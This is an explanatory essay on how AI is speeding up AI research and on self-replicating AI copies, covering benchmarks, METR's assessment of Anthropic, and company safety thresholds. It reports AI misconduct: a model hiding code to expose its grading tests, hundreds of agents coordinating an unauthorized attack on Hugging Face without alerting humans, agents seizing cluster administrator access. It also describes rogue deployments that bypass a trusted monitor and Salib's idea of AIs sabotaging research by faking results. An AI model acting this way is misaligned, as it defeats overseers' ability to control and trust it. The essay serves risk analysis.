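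OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 17 percent of them. In PaperBench (2025), also from OpenAI, agents have to reproduce 20 AI research papers without the original code, and graders check 8,316 small requirements. The best agent scored 21 percent. On three of the papers, doctoral-level researchers scored 41 percent after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27 percent.

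Those scores are far out of date. According to a thread by wunan on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic described all its AI research tests as close to saturation, meaning that scores were near the maximum. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6, completed two of three research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. When scores are near the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one, so testers need longer tasks.

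### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first work through most of a set of over a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages their successful times. Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

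p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and b is how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80 percent chance on a three-hour task and a 33 percent chance on a 24-hour one.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knew the code would need less time. A 50% success rate overall can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

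The newsletter Understanding AI gives these horizons:

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months on average. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly in the easier range, unlike later gains.

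In 2026, the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that horizon values above 16 hours were unreliable. Forecasting AI Futures extrapolated a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview from the model's gain on a different index.

Cheating also makes test results less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

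In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

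Research requires judgment about which questions to study, and no program can check whether that judgment is good. Developers can use rewards to train a model on problems with checkable answers, so models may improve faster at coding and mathematics than at choosing research questions. It is still unclear how much getting better at coding and mathematics also makes a model better at choosing what to study.

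### Research runs lasting hours or days

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 36 tasks in four areas: developing AI models, speeding up computer systems, solving puzzles, and writing code for graphics chips. Each task starts with a working but deliberately mediocre program, which the model has 2 to 12 hours to improve. An automatic checker then scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting program and an expert's solution. Every model tried each task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

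Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 in average score, but 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted only the best of each model's three attempts. The weaker models could often find good solutions, but less reliably. A company with an automatic checker can run several attempts and keep the best, so unreliable agents may still be useful for research.

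The model-development tasks are the closest to redesign. In these tasks, the agents' changes nearly always ran, but the agents were worse than in any other area at keeping gains and recovering from setbacks. Experience from other tasks raised the average score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.093 but lowered that of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.017, since notes can pass on wrong conclusions as well as useful discoveries.

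Li and colleagues also had AI judges look for new ideas in the best solution each model found for each task. The judges rated only 3 of the 252 solutions as novel, while the others mainly adapted or combined established techniques. Li and colleagues conclude that current agents are more like engineers optimizing a system than independent researchers. Human engineers may also rarely invent a new method in 12 hours, and it would help to know how often they do. Much AI progress comes from many small optimizations, so agents that can only optimize could still speed it up.

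### Ten agents train a model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, tested agents on a longer job with a less clearly defined goal. Ten agents, each using a different leading model, had to turn the same 30-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia into a useful assistant. The base model couldn't end its answers because nobody had trained it to stop. Each agent had up to 144 hours, 1,000 hours of graphics-chip time, and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the final version without human help.

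Nvidia had already made its own assistant from this base model, and Huang and colleagues used it as the yardstick:

progress = 100 × (agent's model − base model) / (Nvidia's assistant − base model)

A score of 0 means no improvement over the base model, and 100 means equal to Nvidia's assistant. All ten agents produced a working assistant. The one trained by GPT-6 Astra did best, with a median of 76 across 12 benchmarks. In blind comparisons of answers, people preferred Nvidia's assistant to this one, but the two were level after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

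Human judges ranked the model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, eighth out of ten. More computing power didn't guarantee a better model either. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and used 19 hours of chip time, but people rated its model above those of two agents that had each used about 1,000 hours.

The agents then received people's votes on their models and three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten models moved closer to Nvidia's assistant in the adjusted ratings, though their benchmark scores hardly changed. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, and its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash became much more likely to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents had received no instructions about safety.

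RSI Arena covers only post-training, and the agents trained a model much smaller than the leading models they ran on. None of the agents built a successor that could take over its job. Still, the best agent did in six days work that normally takes a team of specialists, and came close to the quality of Nvidia's work.

### An agent that improves research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AIDE², that came closer to a loop in which one agent improves the next. An inner agent works on research tasks within a fixed budget. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's scaffold, and the system runs the new version on the same tasks. It keeps the rewrite only if the new version scores higher on data the inner agent could not see.

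In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people at the company Weco AI had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks not used in the run, one of them in weather forecasting. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate at which the inner agent gamed its score fell from 55 to 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for the human-built agent, although the system had not selected for less gaming.

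The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so improvements didn't arrive faster as the run went on. That is unsurprising, because the human-built agent, not the improved agents, proposed all the rewrites, and the underlying models never changed. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the improved agents in that role. It kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at this than the human-built agent, as a self-reinforcing loop would require.

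### Programmers with and without AI

Benchmarks leave out the time a person spends explaining the task, checking the result and fixing mistakes, so they can't show how much time AI saves that person. METR (2025) measured AI's effect on working time in a randomized trial. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19 percent longer, even though the programmers thought AI had made them faster. When METR gave some of the same tasks to an agent working alone, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review.

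The AI tools in that trial were from early 2025. METR's follow-up, described in its February progress report (METR, 2026), suggested that newer tools do speed up the work. By then, however, the method had become unreliable. Recruiting gets harder as the tools improve, and many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some also left out of the trial the tasks that AI would help with most.

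Companies can ask their staff instead, but the 2025 trial showed how far off such answers can be. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found the company's staff survey to be weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for the models in question.

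### Eight times as much code

Favaro and Clark's June essay "When AI Builds Itself" reports eight times as much code per quarter at Anthropic, but progress could have increased much less. Huang and colleagues cite another Anthropic report, according to which the company's models already lead about a quarter of its research and development.

Researchers also have to choose ideas, wait for experiments and interpret the results. Suppose coding takes up 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. Coding then takes 5 percent of the original time and the other work still takes 60 percent, so the whole job is only about 1.5 times as fast.

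Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, works through a related puzzle. Suppose people spent half their time coding before AI, and every project needs a fixed amount of code per hour of other work. Even if coding became instant, people could only double the time they spent on other work, so they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code must therefore mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that people now write more code for each useful result. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with some of his modeling.

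The second explanation is plausible because code that takes little effort to write is worth writing even when it is unlikely to be useful. A reader of Kwa's essay said that in product development, people can now test more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. An AI company might likewise run many more analyses or build better internal tools without finding a better way to train a model.

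Data from real work also give lower figures than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR's older tasks couldn't measure such long horizons. But METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

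### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Finding out whether AI's help speeds up research overall requires examining the pace of progress itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, did about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

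METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The published part of the calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind such an index. The method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on a single scale, using the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that took different tests can be compared through other models that took both. The index can keep rising after models reach the maximum score on older benchmarks, as long as harder ones can be added.

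METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

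Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up depend on which line is fitted to the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) drew several alternative lines through METR's graph. One of them, a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit quite well. That would still be a speedup, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

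Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability have accelerated since 2023, and linked this to the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. People can find a better training method without much help from AI, and progress may then speed up until the gains from that method run out.

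*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

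Outsiders can't check the reasons for most of these judgments. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR listed what was missing and could state its main conclusions freely, but it noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so even its staff saw only part of the evidence.

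The assessment did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

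### What a doubling requires of researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive if it has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra divides progress into two sources, more computing and better methods. If each used to contribute half and computing keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

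Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, making methods improve three times as fast without more experiments takes nine times as much work, and twice as fast takes four times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to roughly tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

A tenfold gain here means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is more valuable than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, close to her estimate. Their reports support it only weakly, because programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed.

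Her result also depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In her simple model, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes about six times as much work. If thinking replaces experiments less well (ρ = −0.5 in the formula from the previous section), it takes about 14 times as much. If a 14-fold increase seems implausible, either experiments are less of a bottleneck than ρ = −0.5 implies or AI has contributed less to the doubling than METR thinks.

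### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported a different result in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and investment.

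Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the laboratory, described AI's role differently in an interview published on November 29. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown since October, or he may have used the term for any help from AI in building the next model. We can't tell which from an interview, and METR has not published a comparable assessment of Google DeepMind.

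AI may be contributing to research even if the rate of progress is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, keeping up that rate takes more effort, and AI may be supplying some of it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic could therefore be getting similar help from AI and still see different trends, for example because their computing power or staff grew at different rates. Anthropic could also be getting more help because it has found better ways to use AI in its research.

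### Comparing a speed-up with a copy

A replication test has a visible result, because the copy on the second machine either answers requests or does not. A research speed-up is a ratio, and nobody can observe the bottom half of it:

speed-up = progress with AI / progress there would have been without AI

The same test scores are consistent with different speed-ups from AI. Suppose Anthropic's progress has doubled. If it would have stayed at the old rate without AI, the speed-up is 2. If it would have risen by 20 percent anyway, the speed-up is about 1.7, which is what METR's guess of 80 percent implies. If it would have risen by half, the speed-up is 1.3.

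In replication tests, researchers know what caused the result but not whether it would happen against real defenses. A company's progress happens under real conditions, but its cause is uncertain. A tester can also repeat a replication attempt 50 times and calculate a success rate, whereas Anthropic has only one history to study, and METR had to estimate a trend from a modest number of models.

Outsiders can also test for replication more easily than they can measure how much AI speeds up research. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and check whether it replicates. Measuring the speed-up at a company requires its records of staff, computing and unreleased models. These are among the company's most valuable secrets, and it can decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

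Replication tests can also give earlier warning than measurements of the pace of research. If a model copies itself in a sealed-off network, researchers learn that it can do so before any copy has spread. Faster research becomes visible only after it has produced several new models. In the eleven weeks that METR spent on its assessment, a company working at twice its old pace would have made as much progress as it used to make in about five months.

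## How the two routes depend on each other

Testers measure copying and AI research separately, but an AI company that automates its research does both at once. It uses copies of one model as researchers, and if their work succeeds, a better model replaces them all.

### Copies as researchers

Once a company has a model that can do research, it can start as many copies as its chips can run. If further training makes one copy better at finding errors in training code, the company can replace all the others with copies of it the same day. The main limit is the cost of running each copy.

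Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research. It uses half of them to run AI researchers and half for the researchers' experiments, and both matter equally:

research speed ∝ √(number of researchers × chips for experiments)

If each copy needs ten chips, the company has 5,000 researchers. Better software can reduce the number of chips each copy needs, which adds researchers without adding hardware.

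| Chips per copy | Researchers | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 3.2 |

Taking chips away from experiments to run more AI researchers wouldn't help. If each copy needs one chip, a company that used 90 percent of its chips for researchers could run 90,000 copies, but its research would be 40 percent slower than with an even split.

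Research also makes copies cheaper, which closes the loop in the growth model described earlier. The same savings help escaped copies. In the earlier example, a rented copy earned $30 an hour, paid $20 for hosting, and took 60 days to pay for another copy. If better software cut the hosting cost to $10, the surplus would double and the price of a new copy would halve, so the population would double every 15 days. Competition would probably lower the copies' earnings too, but a company that publishes a more efficient model still makes copying easier for everyone, including escaped copies.

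### Whether escaped copies fall behind

In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, argued that AI safety researchers were neglecting ARA. He thought that people could never fully remove an open-weight model that could support itself financially, adapt and avoid detection. Selection would then favor the copies that were most capable and hardest to shut down. He estimated a 60 percent chance that such a model would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

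Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disagreed. He argued that escaped copies would have to hide and fight off removal while improving as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power. He thought a superintelligent AI could do this, but he considered the danger overrated for models at or slightly above human level. He worried much more about the millions of other models that companies would meanwhile be running, some of them on work as sensitive as AI research. He added that researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it was easy to measure and roughly tracked other dangers, and that people had come to treat it as a major danger in itself.

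The rental arithmetic supports Ngo. At the original prices, each copy had a surplus of $240 a day. A thousand copies would need almost six years to save $500 million, roughly the price of one frontier training run, and they couldn't pay for new copies in the meantime. A hundred thousand copies could save that much in three weeks, but they would spend $48 million a day on hosting, which would be hard to hide from the police.

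Ryan Greenblatt agreed that escaped copies probably couldn't keep up under normal conditions, but he worried about what would happen if governments slowed AI development. Authorities can find a company's offices and employees, while escaped copies could carry on. Greenblatt guessed that escaped powerful AI systems might make a serious slowdown 20 percent less likely to work. Ngo replied that governments able to coordinate a slowdown could also cut off most of the copies' computing power. Hjalmar Wijk thought it would still be hard to get rid of the copies completely, because they could split into hundreds of independent cells and recruit people to buy chips for them, but he didn't claim they could get even 5 percent of the world's chips.

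Segerie pointed out that escaped copies might not have to do the research themselves. Open-source developers would keep finding ways to compress models, distill them and spread them over many machines, and the copies could use the results.

The progress of open-weight models in 2026 supports this reply. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. In the Palisade and Anthropic experiments, agents installed models other than their own, so an escaped agent could in principle download each new open model and hand its work to that model. The copies would then improve without training anything, but only as long as companies kept releasing better open models.

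Hardware limits how many copies could do this, because the best open models don't fit on household devices. Open models can also fall further behind in ability while their lag in months stays constant. If the leading laboratories double their pace, a four-month lag covers as much progress as an eight-month lag did before. Companies also have stronger models they haven't released.

Ngo's objection is a strong argument against the idea that escaped copies would overtake the leading laboratories. It is much weaker against the idea that they could become a permanent source of crime and damage, because copies that fall behind can still do harm if they find enough poorly defended machines. His concern about models in sensitive jobs looks better founded than it did in 2024, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own computers, and no escaped population of copies is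 known to have done anything comparable.

### What an AI with its own aims would choose

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable system as people do. Many arguments about AI risk assume instead that an AI with aims of its own would improve itself if it could, because a more capable system is better at achieving almost any aim. Salib uses "want" and "fear" to mean only that an AI would act as if it had such feelings.

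His argument uses three familiar premises. A very capable system can have any aim. Whatever its aim, it will usually benefit from getting resources and avoiding shutdown. And it is hard to give a system exactly the aim its maker intends, which researchers call the alignment problem. An AI that builds a stronger successor without solving this problem may compete with the successor for resources and lose.

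Giving the successor the same training goal may not solve the problem. Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips. If its training rewards it only for the clips it makes itself, a successor trained with a copy of that reward would compete with it for steel. Sharing one reward doesn't guarantee agreement either, because a system may learn to value something that accompanied the reward during training. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, while its successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and learn to value casting. The successor would then make more paper clips, but it would be wasting metal by the first AI's values.

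Salib cites an experimental example of this kind of mistake. Researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key, in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. To pass on exactly what it had learned to value, an AI would have to find those values among billions of weights, and Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to do this.

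An identical copy needs no new training, so it keeps whatever the original learned to value. Salib points out that identical aims can still conflict if they refer to the system itself, so copying is not as safe an alternative to redesign as it looks. For example, two copies that both want more bent metal in the world can work together, but they compete if each wants to be the one that bends it. Salib expects aims that refer to the system itself to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

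Salib expects AI systems to be able to recognize the danger of a stronger successor before they can build one, and to be able to build one before they can solve the alignment problem. If the choice were theirs, progress would therefore level off at roughly human ability until they solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easier than Salib expects, people could probably solve it too.

The argument is strongest against training new weights. If an agent changes only its scaffold, it can read the changes and undo them, and the values stored in its weights stay the same. Scaffold changes alone improved the research agent in the AIDE² experiment. Salib also considers faster hardware a relatively safe way for an AI to improve, though he thinks building it would give people more chances to notice. A cautious AI might therefore copy itself, improve its scaffold and look for faster chips without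 retraining its weights.

An AI might also decide that building a successor is worth the risk that the successor won't share its aim. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of achieving its aim on its own, and a successor would have a 50 percent chance of achieving whatever it aimed at. If the successor is 30 percent likely to share the first AI's aim, building it raises the chance of success to 15 percent (0.3 × 0.5). The worse the AI's prospects without a successor, the more attractive building one becomes. Companies worsen those prospects by retiring old models when better ones arrive.

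At present, people make this choice. Competing companies assign their models to work on the next generation, so a model that objected would have to refuse or do the work badly. Salib suggests that AI systems might agree to resist improvement, and might even stop people from building stronger AI by corrupting data, adding bugs or faking results. He thinks this could save humanity from superintelligence. But a company whose models secretly ruin its experiments has already lost some control over them.

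Salib thought such an agreement would be easier because only a few AI systems would be able to improve themselves at first. But several companies each run many copies, which makes an agreement harder unless copies of the same model reliably act alike. People could also bypass the AI systems' reluctance. Salib acknowledged that millions of human-level copies coordinating freely might amount to a superintelligence without any redesign.

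Salib's prediction is about systems that protect their own aims and have some influence over AI development. Nobody has shown that today's models are like that, so the faster progress at Anthropic since he wrote doesn't refute his prediction.

### Cooperation and shared faults

Karnofsky's argument that copies could defeat humanity by sheer numbers depends on the copies cooperating. A company that uses thousands of copies as researchers needs them to cooperate too, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested AI agents in situations where they could help others at no disadvantage to themselves. More capable agents were not reliably more cooperative. OpenAI's o3 model achieved only 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the smaller o3-mini achieved 50 percent.

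The Hugging Face attack suggests the opposite. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission, and 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Jack Clark of Anthropic worries that AI systems are better at coordinating than people and much faster.

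The difference may have arisen because the OpenAI agents had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle, so each could use what the others found. Agents in the experiments by Yadav and colleagues gained nothing by helping. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, because some of the OpenAI agents ended their own runs early to benefit the group. Instructions also matter, since the Claude copies that attacked one another in Anthropic's experiment had conflicting orders.

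Identical copies also have identical faults. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 percent of the serious errors in a piece of research. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 percent of the errors. If they are copies that overlook the same errors, they will together still miss 10 percent, and adding more copies won't help. Real copies would fall between these two cases, because a model's outputs vary from one run to the next. Copying spreads a fault to every office and server where the present model works, and redesign can pass it on to later models.

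A large group of people usually includes someone who will object or report what is going on. Platformer reports that outside investigators found only three to six cases in which an OpenAI agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1 percent chance of telling someone, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about 1 in 170,000. Their silence suggests that they had similar dispositions or influenced one another.

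The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to help analyze the records. They said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, although they hadn't noticed any specific case. A company can reduce this problem by using a different model for the checking, but models trained on similar data may still share some faults.

Shared faults can help defenders too. A method that detects or stops one escaped copy should work on every identical copy, and a company can correct a fault in all the copies it controls with a single update. Both advantages shrink if escaped copies train themselves further, because they begin to differ from one another.

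### Unauthorized copies inside an AI company

A copy that stays inside an AI company avoids most of the disadvantages Ngo described, because the chips, the training code and the next model are already there. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a rogue deployment as running a model without the developer's safety measures. The definition covers an AI that escapes to outside servers, a thief who runs a stolen model, and an AI that secretly runs itself in its developer's data center.

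An internal rogue deployment could start during ordinary work. Suppose a company has a trusted model check everything its research agent does. The agent has access to its own weights because its job is to improve them. It writes a program that loads the weights and starts another agent, which the trusted model doesn't check. Redwood Research estimates that twenty lines of simple code might be enough.

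A copy that stays inside a company's data center may be harder to prevent than one that escapes, because the company can limit how much data leaves but that limit doesn't affect copying inside. At 10 gigabytes a day, a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take about five months to get out.

Even a small internal rogue deployment can be useful to the AI. With ten chips for one hour, the AI might perform thousands of unmonitored actions while looking for a more permanent place to run. Redwood Research argues that an AI of roughly human ability would need many actions to cause a catastrophe, so monitoring would normally have many chances to catch it. Starting a rogue deployment takes far fewer actions, and the monitoring doesn't cover what the AI does there afterward.

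On the other hand, the company knows where its data center is and can shut it down, which nobody can do with copies scattered around the world. A shutdown would be expensive and would stop the company's own research, so managers would need good evidence of a problem. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI agents inside leading companies plausibly could have started small rogue deployments at that time, but could not have made them very hard to remove.

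The danger may have grown since then. According to Platformer, OpenAI found that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between July 13 and 19. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment after that, though he doubted there had been one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in August that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment within six months.

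In Cotra's scenario, the copying route leads to the redesign route. The unauthorized agents bring newer, more capable models into their group, try to give them the group's aims, and weaken the company's monitoring. The newer models then protect and expand the group while the company keeps paying for the chips. Redwood Research mentions a shorter path, in which an AI plants harmful examples in its successor's training data. This might take only a few actions and wouldn't require a rogue deployment.

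In Cotra's scenario, the agents have to make a more capable model share their aims, which Salib considers about as hard for AI systems as for people. If they failed, they could lose control of the new model too, but that wouldn't give control back to the company.

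## How company safety frameworks treat the two routes

In 2023, Anthropic's policy could require stronger safeguards if a model was able to replicate itself, but it had no threshold for AI research. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for AI that does AI research, and none had one for self-replication. The companies made this change in 2024 and 2025, before agents in tests had hacked into servers and installed working copies of models.

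### Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) was one of the abilities that would trigger the third level, ASL-3. A model would meet the ARA threshold if it succeeded about half the time on a set of tasks related to replication.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced the ARA threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but the safeguards would not change automatically. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had chosen ARA partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that this level of ability didn't require ASL-3. By then its tests measured something broader than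 copying. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) describes replacing the original placeholder tasks with better tests of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development, because progress might then outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. By February 2026, it was hard to rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but acknowledged that this decision was more subjective than it would have liked.

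Two weeks later, Anthropic introduced a single threshold in version 3.0, the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Doubling progress takes much more than doubling productivity, so the threshold would have been far lower under the second reading. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant progress.

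Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, there are two ways to meet the threshold:

- Replacement: Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.
- Acceleration: Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

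If the rate of progress doubles, two years of progress happen in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing and better methods normally make training nine times as effective in a year. At the doubled rate, they would make it 81 times as effective (9²).

The July version also clarified that the acceleration condition isn't met if AI only keeps progress at its old pace. If ideas are getting harder to find, for example, progress might have slowed to half its old pace without AI. By preventing that slowdown, AI would have doubled the speed of research without meeting the condition. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That makes sense for detecting an explosion, but people can also lose control of research that proceeds at the usual pace if AI does nearly all of it. The replacement condition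 applies only once AI could do the jobs of the entire research staff.

In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A threshold based on forecasts can give earlier warning than one based on observed results, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

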